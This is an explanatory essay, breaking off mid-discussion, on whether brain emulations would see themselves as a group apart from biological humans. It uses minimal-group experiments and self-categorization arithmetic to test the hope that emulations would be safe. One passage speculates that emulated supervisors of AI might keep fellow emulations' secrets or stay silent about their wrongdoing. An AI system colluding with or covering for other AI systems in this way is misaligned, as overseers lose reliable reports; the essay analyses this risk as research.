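# Would Emulated Minds See Themselves as a Separate Group from Biological Humans? Social Identity Theory Applied to Brain Emulation

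## Emulated minds, social identity, and why the question matters

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Writers also call it an upload, an emulated mind or, following the economist Robin Hanson, an "em". Nobody has made one. The idea interests people who worry about artificial intelligence because some of them expect emulations to be safer than AI that isn't copied from a human brain, since an emulation would start out with a human being's values and attachments.

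Whether they are right depends partly on whom an emulation would continue to count as "us," a question from social psychology. A person who woke up as software might still feel part of humanity. She might also come to see other emulations as her own group and biological humans, whose minds run on living brains, as a separate one.

### What an emulation is, and how it would differ from a living person

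*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain without necessarily reproducing its internal processes. An emulation gives those outputs because it reproduces the brain's internal causal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The same distinction applies to loyalties. A diary-trained model that writes fondly about the diarist's hometown has learned a way of writing, while an emulation of the diarist would contain whatever in her brain makes her care about the place, and that would keep operating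 in situations the diary never covered.

The phrase "one particular human brain" excludes some digital minds. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) describes a thought experiment about Emma, a digital brain that a fictional company makes by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma has no earlier life as a particular person, so she has no earlier loyalties to keep or lose. The question here concerns emulations that do have such a past.

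An emulation would differ from the living person in its substrate, the physical material a mind runs on, because it would run on computer chips instead of neurons. It would also lack a body unless someone supplied a virtual or robotic one.

Another is speed, since software can run faster or slower than the brain it copies. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that rate, an emulation would live through about eleven months while a biological friend slept for eight hours. The earliest emulations would probably be much slower and few in number. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class AI chips. Based on the memo's forecast, one percent of the world's chips in 2027 could run about 50 emulations.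 Fifty emulations running at human speed would be in a very different social position from Hanson's fast majority, so forecasts about whether emulations would feel like a separate group should specify which case they cover.

The remaining difference is that anyone with an emulation's file can copy the emulation. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans, and most of those copies to be "spurs", which do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a slower speed. He calls all the emulations descended from one person a clan. Ordinary life has no good parallel for this, since identical twins share genes but two new copies would share every memory up to the moment of copying.

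Complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest such map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimeter, and reviewers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, but brain models of this kind take only the wiring and the number of contacts from measurement and fill in the rest with predictions or a single value for the whole brain, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, says he thinks a human brain will plausibly run on a computer within a few decades, though not within a few years.

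Most existing brain models leave out long-term plasticity, the slow change in connections through which a brain learns. The 2026 memo describes emulations built this way as frozen, able to think for a while but not to form new memories. Because acquiring a new loyalty is a kind of learning, a frozen emulation would presumably keep the loyalties the person had on the day of the scan, and emulations could drift away from biological humans only once they can learn. According to the memo, slightly wrong learning rules would probably cause changes like those that follow long-term drug use, in which the person remains recognizable but their emotional regulation and personality shift. It is unknown how such changes would affect the person's attachments.

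No human emulation exists, so there is no direct evidence about how one would see itself. There is, however, half a century of research on how ordinary people sort themselves into groups. The definition of an emulation gives some reason to apply this research, since software that behaves as a certain person would must also share that person's habits of group thinking. The reason is weaker where an emulation's circumstances have no human precedent, such as being copied or running at extreme speed.

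### Why emulations might be safer, and what the argument assumes

The case for emulation as the safer route to powerful AI is that it seems to avoid the alignment problem. People who build an AI from scratch have to give it goals, and they have no sure way of telling whether it ends up with the goals they intended. An emulation would start with the values of the person whose brain it copies. People with human values have, on the whole, managed to live together, so on this view a world with emulations would simply have more people, some of them running on computers.

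Zanichelli and colleagues list the hope of easier alignment among the motives for the field, and Schons writes that it was his main reason for starting, though he has since become less certain of it. Characters in Bradley and Saad's story make a version of the argument, taking comfort from humanity's mostly non-catastrophic record of raising human brains to hold human values. The 2026 memo distinguishes the hope that emulations might be the first very powerful AI, with better values than the alternative, from the hope that copies of trusted people might provide extra human judgment during the dangerous period when others are building powerful AI. The memo predicts that AI will match human ability before anyone can emulate a human brain, in which case emulations would arrive too late to fulfill either hope. That objection concerns only timing, so the argument about values still needs examining.

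The phrase "human values" is a problem because much of what people value is partial. They look after their family, friends, country and side more readily than they look after strangers. A man might risk his life for his countrymen and have little feeling for foreigners, and a perfect copy of him would be just as devoted and just as indifferent. If the copy came to regard other emulations as his countrymen and biological humans as foreigners, his values would in one sense be unchanged, because he would still protect his own. "My own people" works like the word "here", which keeps the same meaning but refers to different things depending on the speaker's position.

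The safety argument therefore rests on an unstated premise, that an emulation would keep placing biological humans inside the group it cares about most. Many of the usual worries about emulation concern damage, such as a poor copy or an operator who later edits the copy's mind, but this premise could fail even in a flawless, unedited copy. That possibility matters especially for the hope about trusted supervisors, because a person can reliably guard the interests of biological humans only if she does not come to see them as the other side. The reassuring record of human values also includes wars, which people with ordinary human values fought on behalf of their own groups.

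Not all values depend on group membership, though. A mother who loves her daughter would presumably still love her after being uploaded, whichever group either of them belonged to. Someone who objects to cruelty wherever it occurs holds a value that doesn't refer to any group. The premise matters only to the extent that good conduct toward biological humans depends on fellow feeling for "us" rather than on personal love or general principle. Critics and defenders of emulation could reasonably disagree about how much of it does.

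### Social identity theory

At the University of Bristol, the social psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out social identity theory, the best-known account of how a collection of people becomes "us." *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) supplements an older view, which they associate with Muzafer Sherif, that groups come into conflict because their interests conflict. From that view alone, one could predict friction between emulations and biological humans on economic grounds, since Hanson thinks that emulations would be similar enough to humans to be close substitutes for them in nearly every job, and that all humans would quickly have to retire. Tajfel and Turner accepted that competition breeds hostility but denied that hostility requires competition. Experiments by Tajfel and colleagues had already found that people favor their own group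 even when only an arbitrary label defines it.

Social identity theory relies on three processes. People categorize themselves and others into groups. They identify with some of their groups, making those memberships part of how they see themselves. They also compare their groups with others. A person's social identity is the part of her self-image that comes from belonging to groups. A group she counts as "us" is an in-group, and one she counts as "them" is an out-group. People want to think well of themselves, so they want the groups they identify with to compare well with others.

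One common result is in-group favoritism, which means rating or treating members of one's own group better. It need not involve ill will toward outsiders. An emulation that hired another emulation over an equally good biological candidate would be showing favoritism, even if it liked biological humans.

Tajfel and Turner also described a scale of social behavior. At one end, people deal with each other purely as individuals, as spouses or old friends nearly do. At the other end, they act purely as members of groups, as soldiers in opposing armies nearly do. The closer people come to the group end, the more uniformly they behave toward outsiders and the more they treat those outsiders as interchangeable.

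The scale matters for emulations because much of the intuitive comfort about them is personal, since an emulation would remember its biological friends. Sherif's field studies at holiday camps give some reason for caution. Boys made friends in the early days, the researchers then put some of those friends on opposing sides, and the friendships gave way easily. The parallel is loose because the friendships were only days old, the camp authorities had arranged the rivalry, and one side had to lose. A thirty-year marriage that has survived one partner's uploading is a different sort of tie. Still, the studies show that real affection can fail when friends are put in opposing groups.

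Emulations' similarity to biological humans could make them more inclined to set themselves apart. Brown's critical review, *Social Identity Theory*, lists the conditions under which Tajfel and Turner expected a group to do this: members must identify with their group, the situation must allow comparison, and the other group must be similar or close enough to be worth comparing with. Tajfel and Turner expected the pressure to be distinct to grow as the groups became more comparable. If so, biological humans would be a more pressing rival to emulations than an utterly alien AI, because humans and emulations are so alike. Brown counts the effects of similarity between groups among five problems for the theory, so this is only a possibility.

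### The three levels of self-categorization

Turner and four colleagues later developed self-categorization theory in a 1987 book. Brown warns against treating the two theories as one. Social identity theory deals with relations between groups, while self-categorization theory is meant to explain group behavior in general, including stereotyping, influence and leadership.

Self-categorization theory starts from the idea that a person can describe herself at different levels of generality. At the personal level, she is an individual, distinct from other individuals. At the intermediate level, she is a member of a group, such as physicists or Muslims, distinct from people outside it. At the widest level, she is a human being, and Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Categorization Theory* describes that level as what she shares with the rest of the species "in contrast to other forms of life". She moves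 between these levels over a day and tends to act on whichever one is in use, which psychologists call the salient one.

Each level depends on a contrast. "I" stands against "you", "we" against "they", and "human" against animals and other living things. In 1987 the last contrast left no difficult cases, because every mind that could call itself human also had a living human body. An emulation would fit neither side. It would have a human being's language, memories and sense of humor, but it would not be a living member of the species, nor would it be another form of life in the way a horse is. Reicher (2016), who co-wrote the 1987 book, mentions that people can define themselves more broadly, for instance as living creatures. That category would include an emulation only if "living" did not require a living body. A category such as "persons" or "thinking beings" would include both kinds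 of mind, but it is an open question whether anyone would feel much attachment to it.

This complicates the safety argument. "Human being" has been the widest group that people ordinarily feel part of, with nobody outside it to compete with. Once emulations existed, "biological human" could become one group among others at the intermediate level, with "emulation" as its counterpart. The theory's structure of levels allows this shift but does not make it inevitable.

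### Label, name and conduct

Emulations might think of themselves as emulations, but they might just as well identify with a copy family, a profession, a nation or a religion. Some of those groups would also include biological humans.

Emulations might also differ in whether they still call themselves human, and the label might not match the group they identify with. An emulation could sincerely call itself human while in practice thinking in terms of "we emulated humans" and "those biological humans". Another might stop calling itself human but stay devoted to the people it grew up with. How an emulation sees itself might depend heavily on who the original person was. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscience theorist at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that if she existed only as thoughts on a computer, she would not consider herself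 alive in a meaningful sense. A faithful emulation of her would start out with that opinion of itself.

Finally, it is unclear whether seeing themselves as a separate group would affect what emulations do, and Brown's review gives evidence on both sides. He and several colleagues studied English passengers on a cross-Channel ferry, some of whom had missed their crossing because French fishermen were blockading the port. Those passengers thought worse of the French as a whole than passengers whose plans were unaffected, and there were signs that the effect was stronger in people who identified strongly as English. Identity may therefore lead people to extend a grievance against a few individuals to their whole group, and an emulation might do the same after a bad experience with one biological employer. But the study measured the passengers' attitudes, not their behavior toward French people.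 Brown also lists the link between identifying with a group and favoring it among the theory's unsolved problems.

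## What minimal-group experiments show about arbitrary labels

If a label alone can make people favor their own group, emulations might start favoring one another before anyone had mistreated or competed with them. The evidence that a label can do this comes from experiments using the minimal group paradigm, in which researchers sort people into groups that mean as little as possible and then have them divide money or points.

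The Yale psychologist Yarrow Dunham explains in *Mere Membership* that Tajfel intended minimal groups as a baseline. Tajfel wanted groups so meaningless that membership would not affect how people behaved. He could then add possible causes of discrimination, such as competition, one at a time to see which mattered, but people discriminated before he had added any.

### The Bristol experiments

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) describes experiments that removed personal gain and existing hostility, two ordinary reasons for favoring one's own side. The participants were boys aged 14 and 15. In one version, each boy guessed how many dots were on a screen, and the experimenters then told him privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another, each boy said whether he preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky,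 and the experimenters told him that he was in the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. In both versions, the experimenters had actually assigned the boys at random.

The boys did not know who else was in their group. Each one divided money between other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group, so he could not deliberately reward a friend. He could not award any money to himself, and at the end he would receive whatever the others had awarded him, as Everett, Faber and Crockett explain in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (2015). His choices therefore could not raise his own pay.

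### One payoff matrix, step by step

The boys made their choices on matrices, grids with one row for each recipient and one column for each way of splitting the award. For each matrix, the boy picked one column. The standard set contains 12 matrices with 13 columns each, according to Kerr's (2017) data archive, *Addressing Replicability Concerns via Adversarial Collaboration*. In one matrix, the in-group member's points run from 7 to 19 in steps of one, while the out-group member's run from 1 to 25 in steps of two. Five of the 13 columns are enough to show how the possible goals conflict.

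| In-group member gets | Out-group member gets | Total | In-group lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 | Largest lead for the in-group |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 | Narrow lead for the in-group |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 | Equal shares |
| 17 | 21 | 38 | −4 | More for both, with the in-group behind |
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 | Most for both, with the in-group furthest behind |

Each step down the table gives both recipients more, but the out-group member gains faster. A boy who wanted as much as possible for his own group would choose 19 for the in-group member and 25 for the out-group member, as would a boy who wanted to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters for everyone. A boy who cared only about equality would choose 13 for each. Giving the in-group member less than 13 is hard to explain unless the boy wanted his own group to be ahead. The largest lead, 7 against 1,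 leaves the in-group member with 12 points fewer than he could have had.

Researchers also use the same numbers with the rows swapped, so that the in-group member's award runs from 1 to 25. In that version, giving 25 points to the in-group member and 19 to the out-group member produces the highest in-group award, the biggest in-group lead and the largest combined total, so a person who favors the in-group doesn't have to sacrifice anything. Researchers compare a person's choices on the two versions to calculate a pull score, which measures how strongly the wish to be ahead pulls against other goals.

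*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that the boys consistently favored their own group, even though doing so reduced the total that both groups received. In a classroom summary, the psychology teacher Travis Dixon gives 12 against 11 as an example of the typical choice and says, without giving counts, that many participants went as far as 7 against 1. The 12–11 choice is probably more representative, since people in these experiments usually mix favoritism with a good deal of fairness. Compared with the neighboring option of 13 each, it gives the in-group member one point less and the out-group member two points less, which puts the in-group member one point ahead.

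The boys believed they shared a taste in painting or a tendency to overcount with the others in their group, which gave them some reason to think they were similar. In 1973, Billig and Tajfel told participants that the groups were random. The participants still favored their own group, but much less strongly. The difference matters for emulations, which would have very good reason to think they had something in common.

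### How well the finding has held up

Later researchers found that membership in an arbitrary group affects much more than how people divide points. Dunham's review covers dozens of effects, many of which appear in early childhood. People trust members of their new group more, remember their faces better and interpret ambiguous events in their favor. They also keep the group's secrets more readily and are more inclined to stay silent when a member does something wrong. These last two effects are relevant to the hope that emulated copies of trusted people could help supervise powerful AI. If emulations had the same tendencies, an emulation assigned to report on other emulations might be a less reliable witness than the person it copies, who would have no such tie to them.

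The finding also extends beyond European schoolboys. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people into groups using a color identification task. Each participant then chose repeatedly between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another person would get considerably more. The odds of choosing the generous option were 4.57 times as high when the other person belonged to the participant's group. At those odds, someone who was generous to an outsider half the time would be generous to a fellow member about 82 percent of the time. Favoritism appeared in every country, although its size varied a good deal.

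These groups were not strictly minimal, because participants first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus. The researchers added the competition to make the groups matter more, so the figure of 4.57 probably overstates the effect of a label alone.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup also measured how willing each person was in general to give up money for others. In all but a few countries, the more generous people favored their own group more, so emulating only kind people might not prevent favoritism. Favoritism was also stronger in countries with less effective governments, as the researchers had predicted. They reason that people who can't rely on institutions fall back on close groups. Early emulations would probably have an unsettled legal position, which might push them in the same direction. But a correlation between countries is weak evidence about how one person would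 respond to a change in circumstances.

Some researchers have had trouble producing the effect. Kerr's archive contains 1993 data from an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting earlier results design a study together. They launched it after a failure to find the usual favoritism, and recruited 412 students at an American and an Australian university to test whether the discrepancy came from the country, from working alone or with others present, or from hearing the instructions instead of reading them. Experienced researchers thought such small details might decide the result, which is a reason not to assume that any label will trigger favoritism anywhere.

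*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's view of human nature, makes the deeper criticism that the matrices stop people from using what they would normally consider, such as who deserves the money, who needs it and who has helped them before. Participants also usually know that they are in an experiment, and they may do what they think the experimenter wants. Dunham has a good answer to the second point. When researchers explained the procedure thoroughly to people and asked them to predict what participants would do, those people expected fair choices, so participants are unlikely to favor their own group just to please the experimenter. But this doesn't answer the first point. A participant who knows only which groups two strangers belong to has nothing else to base a choice on, whereas an emulation would know a great deal about many of the people it dealt with.

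### Why people favor a group that means nothing

Tajfel first suggested that people learn a norm of favoring their own group and apply it even when membership means nothing. According to Dunham, he later dropped this idea because it redescribed the finding without explaining it. He then proposed the motive at the center of social identity theory, that people want their own group to compare well with others. A boy in the Klee group has no group achievements to be proud of, so he can put his group ahead only through the matrix, by choosing 12 points for it and 11 for the other group rather than 19 and 25.

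Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues offered a different explanation, which Everett and colleagues call bounded generalized reciprocity. It is "generalized" because the person who returns a favor need not be the person who received it, and "bounded" because people expect such returns only from within their group. On this view, a Klee boy gives more to Klee members because he expects them to do the same for him, and perhaps because he doesn't want to let the group down. Tajfel's rule against awarding money to oneself was meant to exclude direct reciprocity, but generalized reciprocity was still possible because each boy's pay depended on what the other boys chose.

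The explanations make different predictions when the recipient doesn't know the giver's group. Suppose that Ann can give money to Ben and knows that both of them are in the Klee group. If she wants the Klee group to do well, she should favor Ben whether or not he knows that she belongs to it, because the group gains the same amount either way. If she is protecting her reputation among people who repay one another, she should favor him only when he knows. Yamagishi and his colleagues tested this and reported in 1999 that people favored fellow members when both sides knew about the shared membership, but not when only the giver knew.

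That is strong evidence that expectations matter, but they may not explain all of the favoritism. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup used a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Everett and colleagues point out that, in principle, this game leaves no room for expected repayment, so any generosity should come from caring about the other person's outcome. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's participants still favored their own group. However, they had just finished competing, and people may carry habits of reciprocity into games where no one can repay them. Dunham considers it unsettled whether people favor their groups to feel better about themselves or because they already think well of themselves and extend that feeling to their groups.

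How emulations would behave depends largely on which explanation is closer to the truth. If people want their group to come out ahead, an emulation would favor other emulations even in secret, for instance when grading job applications without being identified as the grader. It might also reject a deal that benefited everyone if biological humans would gain more than emulations. In the matrix, the deal that is best for both sides also leaves the in-group furthest behind. A negotiation over how to share the gains from a new technology could easily have the same structure.

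If expected returns explain most of the favoritism, emulations would tend to favor the group they relied on for help. If the first few dozen emulations worked in separate laboratories and depended on biological staff to keep their computers running, they would have more to gain from the staff's good opinion than from one another's. In the fast-running economy that Hanson imagines, emulations would presumably deal mainly with one another, and the same motive would lead them to favor other emulations. An emulation that others could not identify as one, such as one that worked by text under an ordinary name, would have little reputation among emulations to protect.

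### Favoritism without groups

Both explanations assume that people first come to see themselves as members of a group. Tajfel and Turner thought that such an experiment had to mention groups explicitly, and Billig and Tajfel thought that just using the word "group" in the instructions changed how participants understood the situation. In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025), Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey tested the assumption by leaving the groups out.

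Ramsey describes the experiments in *Group bias and discrimination*, a set of lecture slides. As in the older studies, participants made an arbitrary choice or received a random result, such as the outcome of a coin toss. They then divided money between other people, but the researchers never sorted anyone into groups. Each of these experiments had 238 participants from an online panel in the United Kingdom. A direct comparison used 238 people with group labels and 238 without, and the pattern of favoritism was similar in both conditions. In a simpler task, with 75 people in each experiment, participants gave 43.1 percent more money to someone whose arbitrary result matched their own than to someone whose result differed.

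Ramsey and Deschrijver's results make the older experiments weaker evidence about identity, though Ramsey warns that they are not claiming that groups and social identity are unimportant. A boy who gave more to the Klee group may have thought of its members as "us", or he may just have preferred someone who had apparently made the same choice. Likewise, an emulation might treat other emulations slightly better without thinking of them as "us".

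This would make favoritism among emulations easier to trigger, because being the same kind of mind is a far more striking similarity than overestimating a number of dots. But it would also make favoritism easier to redirect. Apart from what they ran on, an emulation of a Welsh schoolteacher would have more in common with a living Welsh schoolteacher than with an emulated Californian engineer. A preference for similar people could lead the emulation to favor either of them, depending on which similarity it focused on.

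### What the label "emulation" would be enough to do

If people favor others who supposedly share their habit of overcounting dots, the label "emulation" should produce some favoritism in a mind that works as a person's does. That label would also mean far more to its members than a dot-counting habit. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize a review by Pechar and Kranton of more than four decades of minimal-group studies, which found that favoritism increases when people believe that they chose their group or that its members share a common fate. Some emulations would have chosen to be uploaded. All of them would depend on computers that someone else could switch off, and a single law could affect them all. The review also found that favoritism increases when researchers prompt people to think about loyalty or competition and falls when they emphasize equality, so what emulations heard about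 themselves in their first weeks might have some effect on how much they favored one another.

We can't tell from the minimal-group experiments which of several available groups a person would favor, because the experimenters gave each boy one category and hid everything else. A boy in the Klee group might also have supported a football club, but the code numbers didn't show him which other boys supported it. He could not have favored his fellow supporters even if he cared about the club much more than he cared about Klee. Favoritism based on an arbitrary label could therefore be weaker outside the laboratory, where people often know what other groups they share.

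That limitation is serious for emulations because an emulation would start with all of the original person's group memberships. The finding that almost any label can produce favoritism applies to every one of them. It gives as much reason to expect nurses, emulated or biological, to favor one another as to expect emulations of all professions to do so. It also applies to copy families, emulations that share a data center and people uploaded in the same year. Which of these categories an emulation would use depends on what makes one boundary stand out among many, which minimal-group experiments were not designed to test.

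*The minimal group paradigm* compared a standard two-group experiment with one that had three arbitrary groups, and found no significant in-group favoritism when there were three. The suggested reason is that dividing people into two groups encourages them to think competitively, in terms of "us" and "them", and that a third group makes this less likely. This is a single experiment, and according to the paper, the result may hold only for artificial groups. Countries and religions have come into conflict even though there are many of each.

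Still, the number of groups might matter. If emulations ever exist, AI built from scratch will almost certainly exist too, so there would be three kinds of mind rather than the two that discussions of emulation tend to assume. The three-group result suggests that the division between emulations and biological humans would be weaker in such a world. But people might instead reduce the three kinds to two, and then it would matter a great deal whether they grouped emulations with humans or with machines.

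Researchers have begun to adapt the minimal-group method to include AI. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, participants awarded points to a human or an AI whose estimate of a number of dots had either agreed or disagreed with their own. Because the participants were biological humans, a study like this can give some evidence about how people might treat emulations, but not about how emulations would treat others.

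Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) designed a study in many countries that compares favoritism toward an arbitrary group with favoritism toward a first cousin and toward a fellow national. The comparison with the cousin is close to the choice an emulation would face, because its cousins would mostly be biological humans, at least at first, and most other emulations would be strangers. If people favor a cousin much more strongly than a fellow member of an arbitrary group, then the label "emulation" might matter little except in choices between otherwise equal strangers, unless life as an emulation made it more important.

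## How one group boundary becomes salient among many

An emulated nurse from Cardiff would belong to a profession, a city, a country, perhaps a church, and one new group made up of all emulations. The minimal-group experiments suggest she could come to favor any of these groups. Which one is salient, or in use, at a given moment depends on her and on the people around her.

### Accessibility and fit

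Turner and his colleagues adopted the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea that salience depends on two things together. The first is accessibility, or how ready a person is to use a category before she looks at the situation. It depends on her past experience, expectations, current goals and how much the group matters to her. On the nurse's first day as software, "emulation" would be her least practiced category, while she would have used "nurse" and "Welsh" for decades. That could change quickly if every form required her to state which kind of mind she was.

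The other factor is fit, or how well a category matches the differences in people's views. Comparative fit concerns the size of those differences: people look like a group when they differ less from one another than from everyone else present. Normative fit concerns their content, which has to match what the observer expects of that category. Suppose a hospital meeting splits, with every emulation on one side and every biological colleague on the other. If they disagree about money for computers, the staff will probably see a dispute between emulations and biological humans. If they disagree about where to hold the Christmas party, the split is equally clear, but nobody expects emulations to have distinctive views on party venues. The staff would probably look for another explanation, such as that the emulations all work the night shift.

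Fit depends on who else is in view. Haslam and Turner found that people describe the same person as more or less similar to themselves depending on which categories the setting suggests. A psychologist may look like a scientist next to a painter but less like one next to a physicist. So the nurse would probably have no settled answer to whether emulations are "us". *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) treats this kind of switching as a useful ability. In its example, the survivors of a plane crash do best if they can act as individuals, as subgroups or as one unit, as the situation demands. A faithful emulation would keep the ability to switch.

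### The meta-contrast ratio, worked through

Self-categorization theorists measure comparative fit with the meta-contrast ratio, which is the average difference between a category's members and outsiders divided by the average difference among the members. The higher the ratio, the more the category stands out.

In an invented example, a panel has to decide how much of a region's electricity should go to running computers. Each member picks a position from 0 (almost none) to 20 (almost all). Three biological humans choose 1, 3 and 5, and three emulations choose 4, 6 and 8.

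The emulations differ from one another by 2, 2 and 4 points, an average of 2.67. The nine differences between an emulation and a biological human add up to 29, an average of 3.22. Dividing 3.22 by 2.67 gives a ratio of 1.21 for "emulation", so the emulations differ from the biological humans only slightly more than they differ among themselves. The emulation at 4 is closer to the human at 5 than to either of the other emulations. The wider category "human, biological or emulated" has no ratio, because nobody on the panel is outside it.

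Adding three AIs built from scratch, at 16, 18 and 20, raises the ratio for "emulation" to 2.85, because the AIs are also outsiders to that category and are far from its members. The category "human, biological or emulated" now has outsiders too. Its six members differ from one another by 3 points on average and from the AIs by 13.5, so its ratio is 4.5 and this shared category fits best.

The result changes if the two groups start further apart. Suppose the biological humans are at 1, 2 and 3, the emulations at 5, 6 and 7, and the AIs at 14, 15 and 16. "Emulation" then scores 4.88 and the category shared by humans and emulations scores 3.75, so the divide between them remains after the AIs are added.

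| Positions on the panel | "Emulation" | "Biological human" | "Human, biological or emulated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping, no AIs | 1.21 | 1.21 | No outsiders |
| Overlapping, distant AIs (16, 18, 20) | 2.85 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Overlapping, nearby AIs (7, 9, 11) | 1.21 | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| Separated, no AIs | 3.00 | 3.00 | No outsiders |
| Separated, distant AIs (14, 15, 16) | 4.88 | 6.38 | 3.75 |

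In the separated case, an AI would not unite emulations and biological humans, however strange it was. When the AIs are very far away, they account for nearly all the difference between any category and its outsiders. They are the only outsiders to the shared category but just half of the outsiders to "emulation", so the numerator of the ratio is about twice as large for the shared category. The shared category therefore has the higher ratio only if the average difference among its members is less than twice the average difference among emulations. These averages are 3 and 2.67 in the overlapping case, which meets the condition, and 2.93 and 1.33 in the separated case, which does not. A third party can unite emulations and biological humans only if the two still overlap, or nearly overlap, on whatever is being compared.

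The shared category's advantage also shrinks as the ratio of AIs to biological humans increases among the minds an emulation compares itself with. If the overlapping case has thirty AIs instead of three, spread over the same positions, the score for "emulation" rises to 4.20, while the score for the shared category stays at 4.5.

In the row with nearby AIs, the AIs are exactly as close to the emulations as the emulations are to the biological humans. Grouping emulations with AIs as "software minds" would therefore score 1.54, the same as grouping them with biological humans as "human, biological or emulated". The best-fitting categories are "biological human" and "AI built from scratch", at 1.73 each, with the emulations between them. Biological humans also have a higher ratio than emulations in every case that includes AIs, so, all else being equal, the boundary should be more obvious to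 biological humans than to emulations.

The ratio is a rough tool because it uses one scale at a time, and the theory gives no rule for choosing the scale. The ratios for the same nine minds would change if they were compared by how fast they think or by what they run on. Copies of one person would differ so little that almost any comparison would make them stand out as a group. The ratio also leaves out accessibility and normative fit, either of which could outweigh a difference as small as that between 4.2 and 4.5.

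Perceived positions are the ones that count, and they can drift away from the real ones. Tajfel and Wilkes showed people lines of different lengths and found that labeling the longer and shorter lines as separate sets made the difference between the sets seem larger. Rothbart and Lewis (2006) found something similar in a university marching band, where players perceived differences in temperament between sections that were nearly alike. These differences seemed larger to players who had been in the band longer, though the sections were not hostile to one another. If the same thing happened with emulations, the overlapping case could start to look like the separated one merely because people had got used to the label.

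### Teams and race

The arithmetic implies that a boundary people have used all their lives can become less salient when another one fits the situation better. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) provides some of the best-known evidence for this. Before then, psychologists had tried for years and failed to find conditions under which people stopped sorting strangers by race.

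People may give polite answers when asked whether they sort others by race, so the experimenters used a memory test. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw photographs of eight young men who supposedly belonged to two basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each team had two white and two Black players. The students saw 24 sentences from an angry argument, each shown for 8.5 seconds beside the photograph of the man who had said it. Then, without warning, they had to match the sentences to the men.

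The test is hard, and the experimenters were interested in the mistakes. People who mentally sort the speakers by team tend to confuse teammates with one another, while people who sort them by race tend to confuse men of the same race. Each speaker shared both team and race with only one other man, but there were two men in each of the other combinations, so the experimenters halved the error counts for those combinations to correct for chance.

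Students watched the argument for less than four minutes. In the first experiment, all the men dressed alike, and only what they said showed which team they were on. Students sorted them by team (0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1), but about twice as strongly by race (0.67). In the second experiment, the teams wore gray or yellow shirts. Sorting by team rose to 0.79, and sorting by race fell to 0.49. When the experimenters repeated both experiments with photographs of different men, sorting by race fell from 0.57 without the colored shirts to 0.15 with them, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

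The experimenters repeated both experiments with women in place of the Black men, to rule out the possibility that making teams more noticeable simply leaves people less attention for everything else. Sorting by sex stayed very high, going from 0.91 to 0.84, and did not weaken sorting by team. They concluded that people use race only as a stand-in for alliance but treat sex as a basic category in its own right.

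Their own figures make that contrast less sharp than it sounds. In the first pair of experiments, colored shirts cut the surplus of same-race over different-race mistakes by 0.90, from 2.30 to 1.40, and the matching surplus for sex by 0.88, from 4.75 to 3.87. Sorting by sex stayed strong mainly because it started so high. The evidence that race is special comes more from the second set of photographs, where the race surplus fell by 1.49, and from later work. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that signs of peaceful cooperation, even without team colors, also reduced sorting by race, sometimes to nothing, and left sorting by sex unchanged. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2001 experiments, so it isn't an independent check.

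For emulations, the encouraging reading is that people needn't group others by a conspicuous physical difference. Kurzban and colleagues argue that evolution can't have built a category for race into the mind, since our ancestors traveled on foot and almost never met anyone from a distant population. They never met emulations, so by the same reasoning, whether a mind runs on neurons or chips would matter only as a clue to whose side it was on, and would matter less wherever mixed teams made it a poor clue. One possible objection is that people may treat an emulation less like a stranger from another population than like an object, and the ability to tell living things from objects is plausibly very old.

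This test also doesn't settle the question about emulations, because the students were sorting strangers in photographs and belonged to neither team. It can't show whom they counted as "us" or how they would have treated anyone.

### Robots and the idea of one humanity

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) have come closest to testing the third-party effect with machines, in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*. They expected thinking about robots to make people feel closer to humanity as a whole, a feeling they call panhumanism, and this to reduce prejudice against other races, religions and nationalities.

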